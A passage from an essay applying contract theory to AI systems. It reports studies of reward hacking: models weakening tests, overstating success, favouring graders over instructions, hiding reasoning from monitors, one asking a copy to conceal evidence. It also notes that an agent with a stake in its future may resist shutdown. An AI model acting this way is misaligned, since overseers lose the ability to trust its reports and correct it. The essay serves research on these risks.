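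They also prove that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the principal has a good measure of one task and the agent doesn't mind risk. For example, suppose a builder will happily work ten hours for a fixed fee and doesn't care how he divides them between speed, which the client can measure, and attention to detail, which she can't. If the job's value is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, the client can pay the fixed fee, ask for five hours of each, and get a value of 25. If she offers any bonus for speed, the builder puts every hour into speed and the job is worth nothing.

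Hiring practices give this theory some support. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies in which the best predictor of whether a company used its own sales staff, rather than independent representatives, was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. They also note that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically received no performance pay.

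The fixed wage works only if the agent will do something useful without a bonus, and Carroll's agent would idle. A language model that has learned to imitate good human work seems closer to the builder, because it will attempt most requests without further reward. Training it on a measurable part of the job could then make it worse at the rest.

### When maximising a proxy does harm

How much damage this does depends on what the measure leaves out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a state of the world has several valuable features, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A proxy includes only some of these features. If an agent maximizes the proxy, every omitted feature falls to its lowest possible level, because the agent could otherwise sacrifice some of that feature to raise one that the proxy includes.

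In Neth's example, the true value of a state is happiness plus beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. Resources allow about 3.3 of each, or about 4.25 of one and none of the other, so the agent produces about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. A principal who started with 3 of each is worse off, since her total falls from 6 to about 4.25. But one who started with 2 of each is slightly better off, since her total rises from 4 to about 4.25, even though the agent has destroyed all the beauty.

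Neth therefore looks for a condition that would guarantee harm. If some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and every possible state in which it reaches that minimum is worse than the current one, then maximising the proxy must eventually leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. Neth finds this condition plausible, and it seems to describe many workplaces. A department that rewards publications might benefit if its researchers wrote more papers of slightly lower quality, but not if they wrote endless versions of the same worthless paper.

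Neth's result puts no limit on how long the proxy can be useful before it turns harmful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tie the danger to the agent's ability rather than to time. They consider fixed rewards that depend on outcomes rather than on the agent's actions. In their example, a robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe, while a supremely capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between these two cases.

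In one example from Marklund and colleagues, a utility company uses a coding agent to run its electricity grid and rewards it for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could forbid either trick once it knew about them. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks to forbid in advance, and prove that, under their conditions, a safe reward would need to contain a prohibitive amount of information about what the designer wants. They recommend limiting what the agent can do, and find that the right limit both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

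A principal who pays for a proxy has reason to fear a more capable agent, while Carroll's principal does not, because her guarantee already covers every action the agent might have available. But the catastrophe depends heavily on the assumptions that the agent finds the best possible way to maximise its reward and that pursuing an arbitrary goal is far worse than doing nothing. The theorem also concerns rewards for outcomes, so it doesn't cover a model that only learns to imitate what people do.

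### Evidence of reward hacking

Reward hacking has become common enough to interfere with measuring what AI systems can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same testing setup. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits flaws in the test or uses forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

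| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust, partly because leaving out the cheating leaves no data for several of the longest tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result. A customer who paid for each completed task would pay for the figure in the bottom row unless she could detect cheating as well as METR can.

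*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, reviews the wider evidence. According to one report it cites, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a coding test. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, used another AI model to check 731 attempts by a later Claude model at a coding benchmark. The checking model classified 63 per cent of the successes as finding a known solution rather than working one out. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

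The behaviour also occurs outside tests. Transluce, a research organisation, searched real coding sessions for cases where models overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It classed nearly 2 per cent of the sessions as severe.

Perhaps the most relevant experiment for contract theory in Rogero's review is one by OpenAI and Apollo Research. They trained OpenAI's o3 model on a set of assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grader rewarded, to test how it responded when human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on. In contract terms, the grader determines the agent's pay, and the instructions are a request that doesn't affect it.

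The evidence is less clear about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third that found the opposite. A faulty measure doesn't make every model cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a dataset of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to reward hack through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize reward hacking from one problem to another, whereas OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models learn it much more readily.

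These findings are mostly about faulty measures rather than private benefits. The models raised their scores in ways that nobody wanted, as contract theory predicts for an agent whose reward depends on the score. The findings are strong evidence that principals often can't see true output, but not that the principal-agent model is wrong about agents. (Whether a trained model reliably chooses the best-rewarded action is a separate question.) One result suggests something closer to private benefits. Rogero reports that in an Anthropic study, models that had learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research.

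Cheating may also become harder to detect. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It added that later models might seem better behaved only because they had learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. In October, METR urged developers to protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure because AI systems were starting to cover up misbehaviour.

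### Can the principal repair the measure?

The contract theorist's most direct reply is to base pay on more observables. Carroll's theorem on affine contracts allows this, but it assumes that true output is among the observables. The theorem can still help if another observable reveals the exaggeration. Suppose the client later sees z, the cost of fixing solutions that didn't work, and that z equals the exaggeration on average and never exceeds the reading m. If she pays half of m − z, she pays half of true output on average, which restores her guarantee of 16.

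She has to delay payment until the failures become known, and the agent must not be able to hide them. If the agent can make z too low, m − z becomes another faulty measure. Neth makes a similar point about the common machine learning technique of combining several proxies, which can all omit the same thing.

She could also audit the agent and withhold its pay if she finds a false reading. Under the half share, faking a reading of 100 earns the agent 50 if undetected, while working nets it 16, so audits must catch at least 68 per cent of fakes to make working pay better. Raising the share lowers this rate only slightly. Even if the agent received all the output, she would have to catch 52 per cent, because a fake always reads 100 and honest work averages 64. If she could also fine the agent 35 under the half share, catching 40 per cent would be enough. Limited liability forbids the fine,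 unless the agent is a company that has put down a deposit.

A developer who trains a model can impose penalties of any size for free, but a larger penalty may also make cheating harder to catch, which would leave it of little use. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can use another AI system to check it for signs of cheating. According to Rogero, when developers build this monitor into the training reward, models can learn to disguise their reasoning while continuing to cheat.

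Another option is to correct the reward after seeing what goes wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes a systematic way to do this. The designer writes a reward and trains an agent on it. People then compare records of the agent's behaviour with those of a reference policy, such as an older system, and say which they prefer. The designer uses these preferences to learn a correction, adds it to the original reward, retrains the agent and repeats the process. The method is designed to keep the original reward where people agree with it, and elsewhere it mainly lowers the reward for behaviour they disliked. In the running example, people who knew the true output would prefer honest work to a false reading, so the correction would remove the reward for the false reading.

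On benchmarks known for reward hacking, the repaired rewards did better than rewards learned entirely from preferences, and required far fewer comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if the true value of each record is a linear function of its known features, the total loss over T rounds grows only like √T. But their benchmarks are control problems rather than tasks for language models, and the method relies on people to recognise bad behaviour. Rogero describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but instead hovered in front of it, fooling the human observer, whose preferences would then have rewarded the hovering.

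The repair also comes after the behaviour, which is acceptable in a simulation but not when an action does irreversible harm. The agent may have many more tricks that nobody has seen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the possibility that if a more advanced agent expects its designer to rewrite its reward, it might withhold information to keep the old one.

Developers can also try to limit the side effects of a faulty reward without fixing it. Rogero reports some success with inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model then learns to cheat as a way of following instructions rather than defying them, which seems to make other misbehaviour less likely. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and some have found gaps in it, so the technique's developers recommend it only as one safeguard among several.

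If the principal can't repair the measure, she can rely on it less. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that restrictions can replace incentives, and that an employer should restrict an employee's outside activities most severely when the main job is hardest to measure. They also advise giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. A developer could similarly reward one AI agent for code that passes tests and have a different agent, whose reward doesn't depend on the test results, review it. This works only if the job can be split, but passing the tests and writing sound code are largely the same work.

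Neth suggests pursuing a proxy only until things start to get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. The principal must be able to notice when true value falls, though not to measure it, and to switch the agent off. In the running example, she would have to realise that the reading of 100 was false, which is the information she lacked.

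## Whether trained agents behave like the agent in the model

Even a principal who measures output perfectly has to rely on how the agent responds to its pay. Under the half share, Carroll's principal can count on 16 because the agent could always net 16 by working and would never settle for less. A real agent might settle for less because it doesn't care about the pay, or cares about it only in some settings. It might also not know that it could work, misjudge what work produces, or be slow to learn which action pays best. Economists can usually assume that a consultant wants money and can estimate the value of a day's work, but they have less reason to assume the equivalent about a trained model.

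### Do models have stable preferences?

The contract model doesn't require an agent to feel or want anything. Bergemann and colleagues point out that economists often treat a preference as just a compact description of consistent choices. If an agent's choices are consistent enough, an observer can give each option a number, called its utility, so that the agent always picks the available option with the highest number. This holds whether the agent is a person or an AI system.

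Some early results suggested that language models choose consistently. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and others, who gave GPT a series of allocation problems and found that its choices often passed standard tests of consistency. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger 2025 study by Mazeika and others, who asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, then fitted utilities to the choices, allowing for some randomness. The larger models were more consistent, and their preferences remained stable when the researchers reworded the questions or translated them into seven languages.

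But utilities that fit a fixed list of choices may not predict a new one. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) therefore changed the options. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six variants of each of a set of statements from Mazeika's list, three with less of what made the outcome worth choosing and three with more. People reviewed the variants and GPT-5.5 checked their order, which left 100 of 146 sets. Other models then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so it should never choose A less often as A gets better. The table shows how often the models passed this test.

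| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better with time to reason, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. The percentages are hard to interpret as a measure of how inconsistent the models are, because a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, while a model that picks A every time passes without responding to any improvement. This kind of mistake still matters for contracts, because if an agent's choices can reverse when an option improves, a principal who raises the pay for an action might see less of it. However, the statements described events in the world, not payments to the model, so pay might not cause reversals at the same rate.

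A model's preferences can also change with the task. Trhlik and colleagues collected 1.2 million choices from five models, asking questions both on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture. Their choices differed by a statistically significant amount in 37 per cent of 300 comparisons between two contexts. The more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent than the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, with differences in 55 per cent of comparisons rather than 25 per cent.

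The other experiment used 50 outcomes of the kind Mazeika and others had studied. The broad order of preference between categories stayed the same across contexts. But the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as how many lives in one region they treated as equal to one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

Suppose a change of that size occurs in the running example, so that the agent treats work as costing 16 units of pay in some contexts and 2.47 times as much, or 39.5, in others. The half share pays 32 on average, so the agent would idle when the cost is higher. The principal can protect herself by planning for the higher cost everywhere. She should then offer 79 per cent of output, by Carroll's formula, and her guarantee falls from 16 to 2.9.

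Unstable preferences make contracts more expensive, but the theory can accommodate them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes evaluating a model as a diverse population rather than as one individual. In contract terms, each context brings out a different type, and the principal can design the contract for the worst one. Bergemann and colleagues similarly suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt. Unstable preferences are a harder problem for a principal who tests a model before deciding what to let it do, because the model may be a different type on the job than it was in the test.

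### Do promised rewards change what a model does?

Stable preferences help the principal only if the agent values something she can offer. A company that runs a model values money, but it is much less clear what a user could offer the model itself.

Researchers have studied language models in principal-agent games since at least 2023, when Phelps and Ranson did so, but the most direct attempt to measure how models respond to contracts is Su's paper on long-lived personal agents. The paper is mainly a proposal, supported by a simulation and one small experiment on real models. Su does not pay the models in either.

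Su observes that a reward can change an agent's choice only by changing what the agent can do, what it gets or what it believes. A promise in a prompt can affect only its beliefs. In Su's experiment, a small DeepSeek model attempted 60 tasks twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a message that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. It completed 54 tasks with the neutral prompt and 52 with the message, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.62).

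This is weak evidence that models ignore incentives. With the neutral prompt, the model completed every task in three of the four groups, so only the 15 tasks in the last group left room for improvement. The promise was also empty, and a rational agent would ignore a bonus it didn't expect to receive. Contract theory therefore predicts the same result for an agent that didn't believe the promise and for one that has no interest in bonuses.

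The other half of the experiment, in which success on the hardest tasks rose to 100 per cent, doesn't show whether trained agents behave like the agent in the model. Su sent the more valuable tasks to a different model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, raised the limit on its reasoning from 1,200 tokens to 3,000, and allowed a second attempt after a failure. The gain came from using a different agent with more resources, and no agent changed its behaviour in response to a contract.

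Su varied the contract in the simulation. Increasing the bonus by 50 per cent raised the return on resources by 1.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Cutting the agent's average level of authority from 3.6 to 1 reduced the return by 75 per cent. These results depend on the formula Su wrote for how hard the simulated agent works, so they are little evidence of how an AI system would respond.

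Su also argues that an agent has more reason to work well if it keeps its memory, permissions and record from one task to the next, because it could then lose future resources by working badly. In the simulation, removing this incentive changed the return by only 0.1 per cent, which Su attributes to bonuses that were already large enough to keep the agent working. Su acknowledges that the incentive is also dangerous, because an agent with a stake in its own future has a reason to resist being shut down.

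There is better evidence that rewards change behaviour during training. OpenAI's o3, for example, came to favour the grader over its human instructions as training went on. But a model in training learns from past rewards rather than reading a contract and then choosing, so it can respond quite differently from the agent in Carroll's model.

### Agents that learn from past pay

A reinforcement learner starts with no information about which actions earn more, so it tries some and repeats those that did. Ivanov and others (2024) developed a framework for such agents, in which the principal offers a contract at each step of a longer task. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, built on it to study what happens when the principal is also a learning program.

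In Tłuczek and colleagues' first game, two agents move around a grid and collect coins. A coin is worth 1 point if it matches the agent's colour and 0.2 if it doesn't, multiplied by the agent's hidden type. Moving has a cost. The principal offers both agents the same share of what they collect and keeps the rest. The researchers measured welfare, the total earnings of the principal and both agents after costs, and averaged it over five runs.

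Welfare was 45.5 with a fixed share of two thirds, but only 3.4 with a principal that learned to maximise its own earnings. The greedy principal also earned less itself. It cannot have earned more than 3.8, because the poorest player lost 0.2 on average, whereas under the fixed share even the poorest player earned 11.2. In a second game, where agents gather resources and build houses, a greedy principal reduced welfare by a smaller proportion, from 180.7 to 134.5.

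In the textbook model, the principal works out how the agent will respond before offering the contract, but a learning principal finds out only afterwards. Until the agents adjust, cutting their share appears only to raise the principal's profit. Tłuczek and colleagues explain that a principal able to adjust instantly would cut the share to zero before the agents had learned to refuse, leaving them no reason to do anything. They therefore made the principal learn much more slowly than the agents, but the greedy principal still failed in the coin game. Tłuczek and colleagues suggest that a share that barely covers the agents' costs gives them little reason to explore and improve.

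The two-thirds share would divide the earnings equally if both agents were equally able; it did not come from Carroll's formula. The results favour a generous fixed share over one that a greedy program keeps adjusting, at least in two small games.

A principal who understands how the agent learns can also exploit it, a possibility that belongs to a literature on learning agents that includes work by Guruganesh and others (2024). Suppose that in each round the agent in the running example picks the action that would have earned it the most over all past rounds. The principal pays half of output for 100 rounds, after which working would have earned the agent 1,600 more than idling. Then she pays nothing. Each further round of work costs the agent 16, so it keeps working for another 100 rounds while she keeps the full output of 64 a round. Over the 200 rounds, the agent nets nothing and the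 principal averages 48 a round, the entire surplus, compared with 32 if she had kept paying half.

The same habit can also hurt the principal. If she starts with a share of 10 per cent, the agent would lose 9.6 a round by working, so after 100 rounds the total payoff from working is 960 below that from idling. When she raises the share to one half, the agent will idle for another 60 rounds before it starts working. If she tried the new contract for only 50 rounds, she would conclude that it had no effect.

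Lotteries over contracts also lose much of their value with this agent, because it responds to the average of past contracts, as if it could not see the share the principal has just drawn. A deployed model that can read its current contract may not behave this way, so these examples apply mainly to systems that are still in training or that keep a record of what they earned.

### An agent that falls slightly short

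An agent that makes small mistakes need not ruin the fixed share, and the size of the damage follows from the original proof. Let U(α) again be the most that the agent can net from the known actions under a share of α. Suppose that the agent's choice may fall short of its best available action by up to ε. Its best action nets it at least U(α), so its choice nets at least U(α) − ε. Costs are never negative, so its average pay is at least that high too:

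αE[y] ≥ U(α) − ε.

The principal keeps (1 − α)/α units for every unit she pays, so her expected payoff is at least

(1 − α)/α × (U(α) − ε).

The agent's mistakes therefore lower the principal's guarantee by at most (1 − α)ε/α. If the agent's share α is 50 per cent, she loses at most one unit for each unit by which the agent falls short. At 40 per cent she loses at most 1.5 units, and at 75 per cent at most a third of a unit.

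| Share | Guarantee if ε = 0 | Guarantee if ε = 4 | Guarantee if ε = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14.4 | 8.4 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| 62.5% | 14.4 | 12 | 9 |
| 75% | 10.7 | 9.3 | 7.7 |

An agent's unreliability is therefore a reason to pay it a larger share. The calculation is the same as for an agent that may gain up to ε from an action in addition to its pay, so the best share is √((16 + ε)/64). A larger share makes working more clearly the agent's best choice, so a mistake of a given size is less likely to matter. At a share of 25 per cent, the agent gains nothing by working, so even the smallest mistake can cost the principal the whole 48 she would earn if work and idling were the only actions.

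The bound also covers learning agents. Suppose the share is constant and the agent's regret against its best single action averages ε per round. The same derivation then applies to the averages. As the agent learns and its average regret shrinks, the principal's average guarantee rises back towards 16.

She may have trouble finding out how large ε is, because she sees the agent's pay but not its costs. It could be large, since an agent that has never discovered that it can work falls short by the full 16, which eliminates the guarantee. Training can also produce some shortfall by design, as with the penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In the earlier example with two answers and a reward-to-penalty ratio of 3, the model still gave the unrewarded answer 31 per cent of the time.

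The proof for the best lottery assumes more exact behaviour than the proof for a fixed share. It relies on the agent's net payoff rising with its share at a rate equal to its output, which holds if the agent picks its best action at every share. An agent that only comes close to its best action can produce much less than this rate implies, so the simple correction above does not apply to the lottery.

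### An agent with the wrong picture of its task

An agent can make the best choice given its beliefs and still do the wrong thing, because its beliefs about what its actions will lead to are false. In *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) studied a principal who knows the true odds of each outcome and hires an agent that doesn't. They generated small random problems with five states, three actions and three steps, and calculated the cheapest contract that would get the agent to do what the principal wanted.

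When the principal knew exactly what the agent believed, she gained from its mistakes. She promised larger payments than she would have to an agent with correct beliefs, but paid out less, because she could attach the payments to events that the agent thought more likely than they were. In the running example, work produces 100 with probability 0.4. Suppose the agent thinks the probability is 0.8. A bonus of 20 for an output of 100 is enough to get the agent to work, because it expects to earn 16. On average, it is paid only 8 and ends up 8 worse off, while the principal keeps 56, which is more than the entire surplus.

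This contract depends on the agent being wrong about the odds. If the agent knows the true odds, it will expect only 8 for work that costs 16, and the principal will get nothing. The auction in which bidders bet on whether their reports would match had the same weakness.

Yılmaz and colleagues also let the principal learn what the agent believes. She has to infer this from the agent's choices, because events follow the true odds whatever the agent believes. She began with a list of about 300 possible sets of beliefs and updated their probabilities over 200 rounds. When the correct set was on the list and each round had three steps, she found it. With one step per round, she sometimes settled on a wrong one. When the correct set was missing, she never settled fully on any of them. Across the experiments, even small errors in her estimate could lead to large losses.

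These results warrant caution because they come from 20 trials of each setting, the agents were not language models, and Yılmaz and colleagues prove no guarantee for the learning method. Their principal also sees which action the agent takes, which a principal in a hidden-action problem can't see.

A fixed share of output offers some protection without any learning. Under such a contract, the agent's choice depends only on the average output it expects from each action. If it misjudges these averages by at most d, it may undervalue work by αd and overvalue another action by αd, so its choice falls short of the best by at most 2αd. Substituting 2αd for ε shows that the principal loses at most 2(1 − α)d.

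If the agent's estimates are off by up to 5 units of output, the guarantee under the half share falls from 16 to 11. The guarantee under the best bonus for an output of 100 falls by a larger fraction, about two thirds, from 5.4 to 1.7, if the agent's estimates of how likely it is to reach 100 are off by up to 5 percentage points. The protection can't help with an error as large as that of the earlier consultant, who underestimated what work produces by 44.

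### When the schedule shapes the agent

So far the agent has had its type before the principal offers the contract, but training reverses that order. Bergemann and colleagues describe a literal reading of AI preferences, on which an AI's preferences are whatever training has reinforced. On that reading, a developer who chooses a reward schedule for training also helps choose the agent's type. The Anthropic study in which reward hacking led to other misbehaviour suggests that the effects of a reward can reach well beyond the rewarded task.

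Training on schedule w produces an agent of type t(w), so the developer's payoff is V(w | t(w)). Changing w affects this payoff through both the incentives and the agent's type. Contract theory covers only the effect of the incentives. Suppose a developer trained a model with a bonus for an output of 100, and it learned to gamble. Under the theory, she should instead pay a half share of output, because work would then earn the agent more than a poor gamble. But if training has given the model a taste for gambling that is worth more to it than 16, it will keep gambling under the new contract.

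Carroll's guarantee for a fixed share still holds when the contract influences the agent's type, as long as the principal allowed for every type that training could produce. For each contract, she already assumes that she will face the worst type she considers possible, so it makes no difference to the calculation whether chance, an adversary or the contract itself selected that type. The condition is demanding because the types in Carroll's model all value their pay, can do the work that the principal knows about, and get no large private benefit from anything else. Training might produce a model that fails to meet any of these assumptions.

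Results that average over types are less likely to hold, because a prior that a developer estimates from models trained on one schedule may be wrong for models trained on another. Permissions that depend on test scores have the same problem. They work well when more capable models are less biased, but that relationship is a product of training and could change if the developer starts to train on the test results. Lotteries have a similar problem. If the developer draws a share and then trains the model on it, the agent's type can depend on the draw, and she loses the advantage of randomising.

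Much of this trouble goes away if the developer stops changing the model before anyone offers it a contract, because events then happen in the order the theory assumes. A lottery that she holds after training can regain its advantage, under the same conditions as with any other agent. Bergemann and colleagues' results on honest reporting also apply, if the model has the same preferences in the test as on the job. Trhlik and colleagues' findings give some reason to doubt that it will, and Bergemann and colleagues add that a model may be unsure whether it is being tested. The fixed share still works only if the agent wants what it receives a share of. A company does, but there is too little evidence to say whether models do. Blocking an action requires the least of the agent, because it works even if the agent has no consistent preferences.

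Freezing a model's weights doesn't completely fix its type, either. Bergemann and colleagues note that AI systems may acquire preferences from their context in ways that people find hard to predict, and an agent that keeps notes for months accumulates a lot of context. A principal who wants to deal with the same type every day could clear the agent's memory between tasks, but that would also remove the agent's stake in its own future, which Su hopes to use as an incentive.
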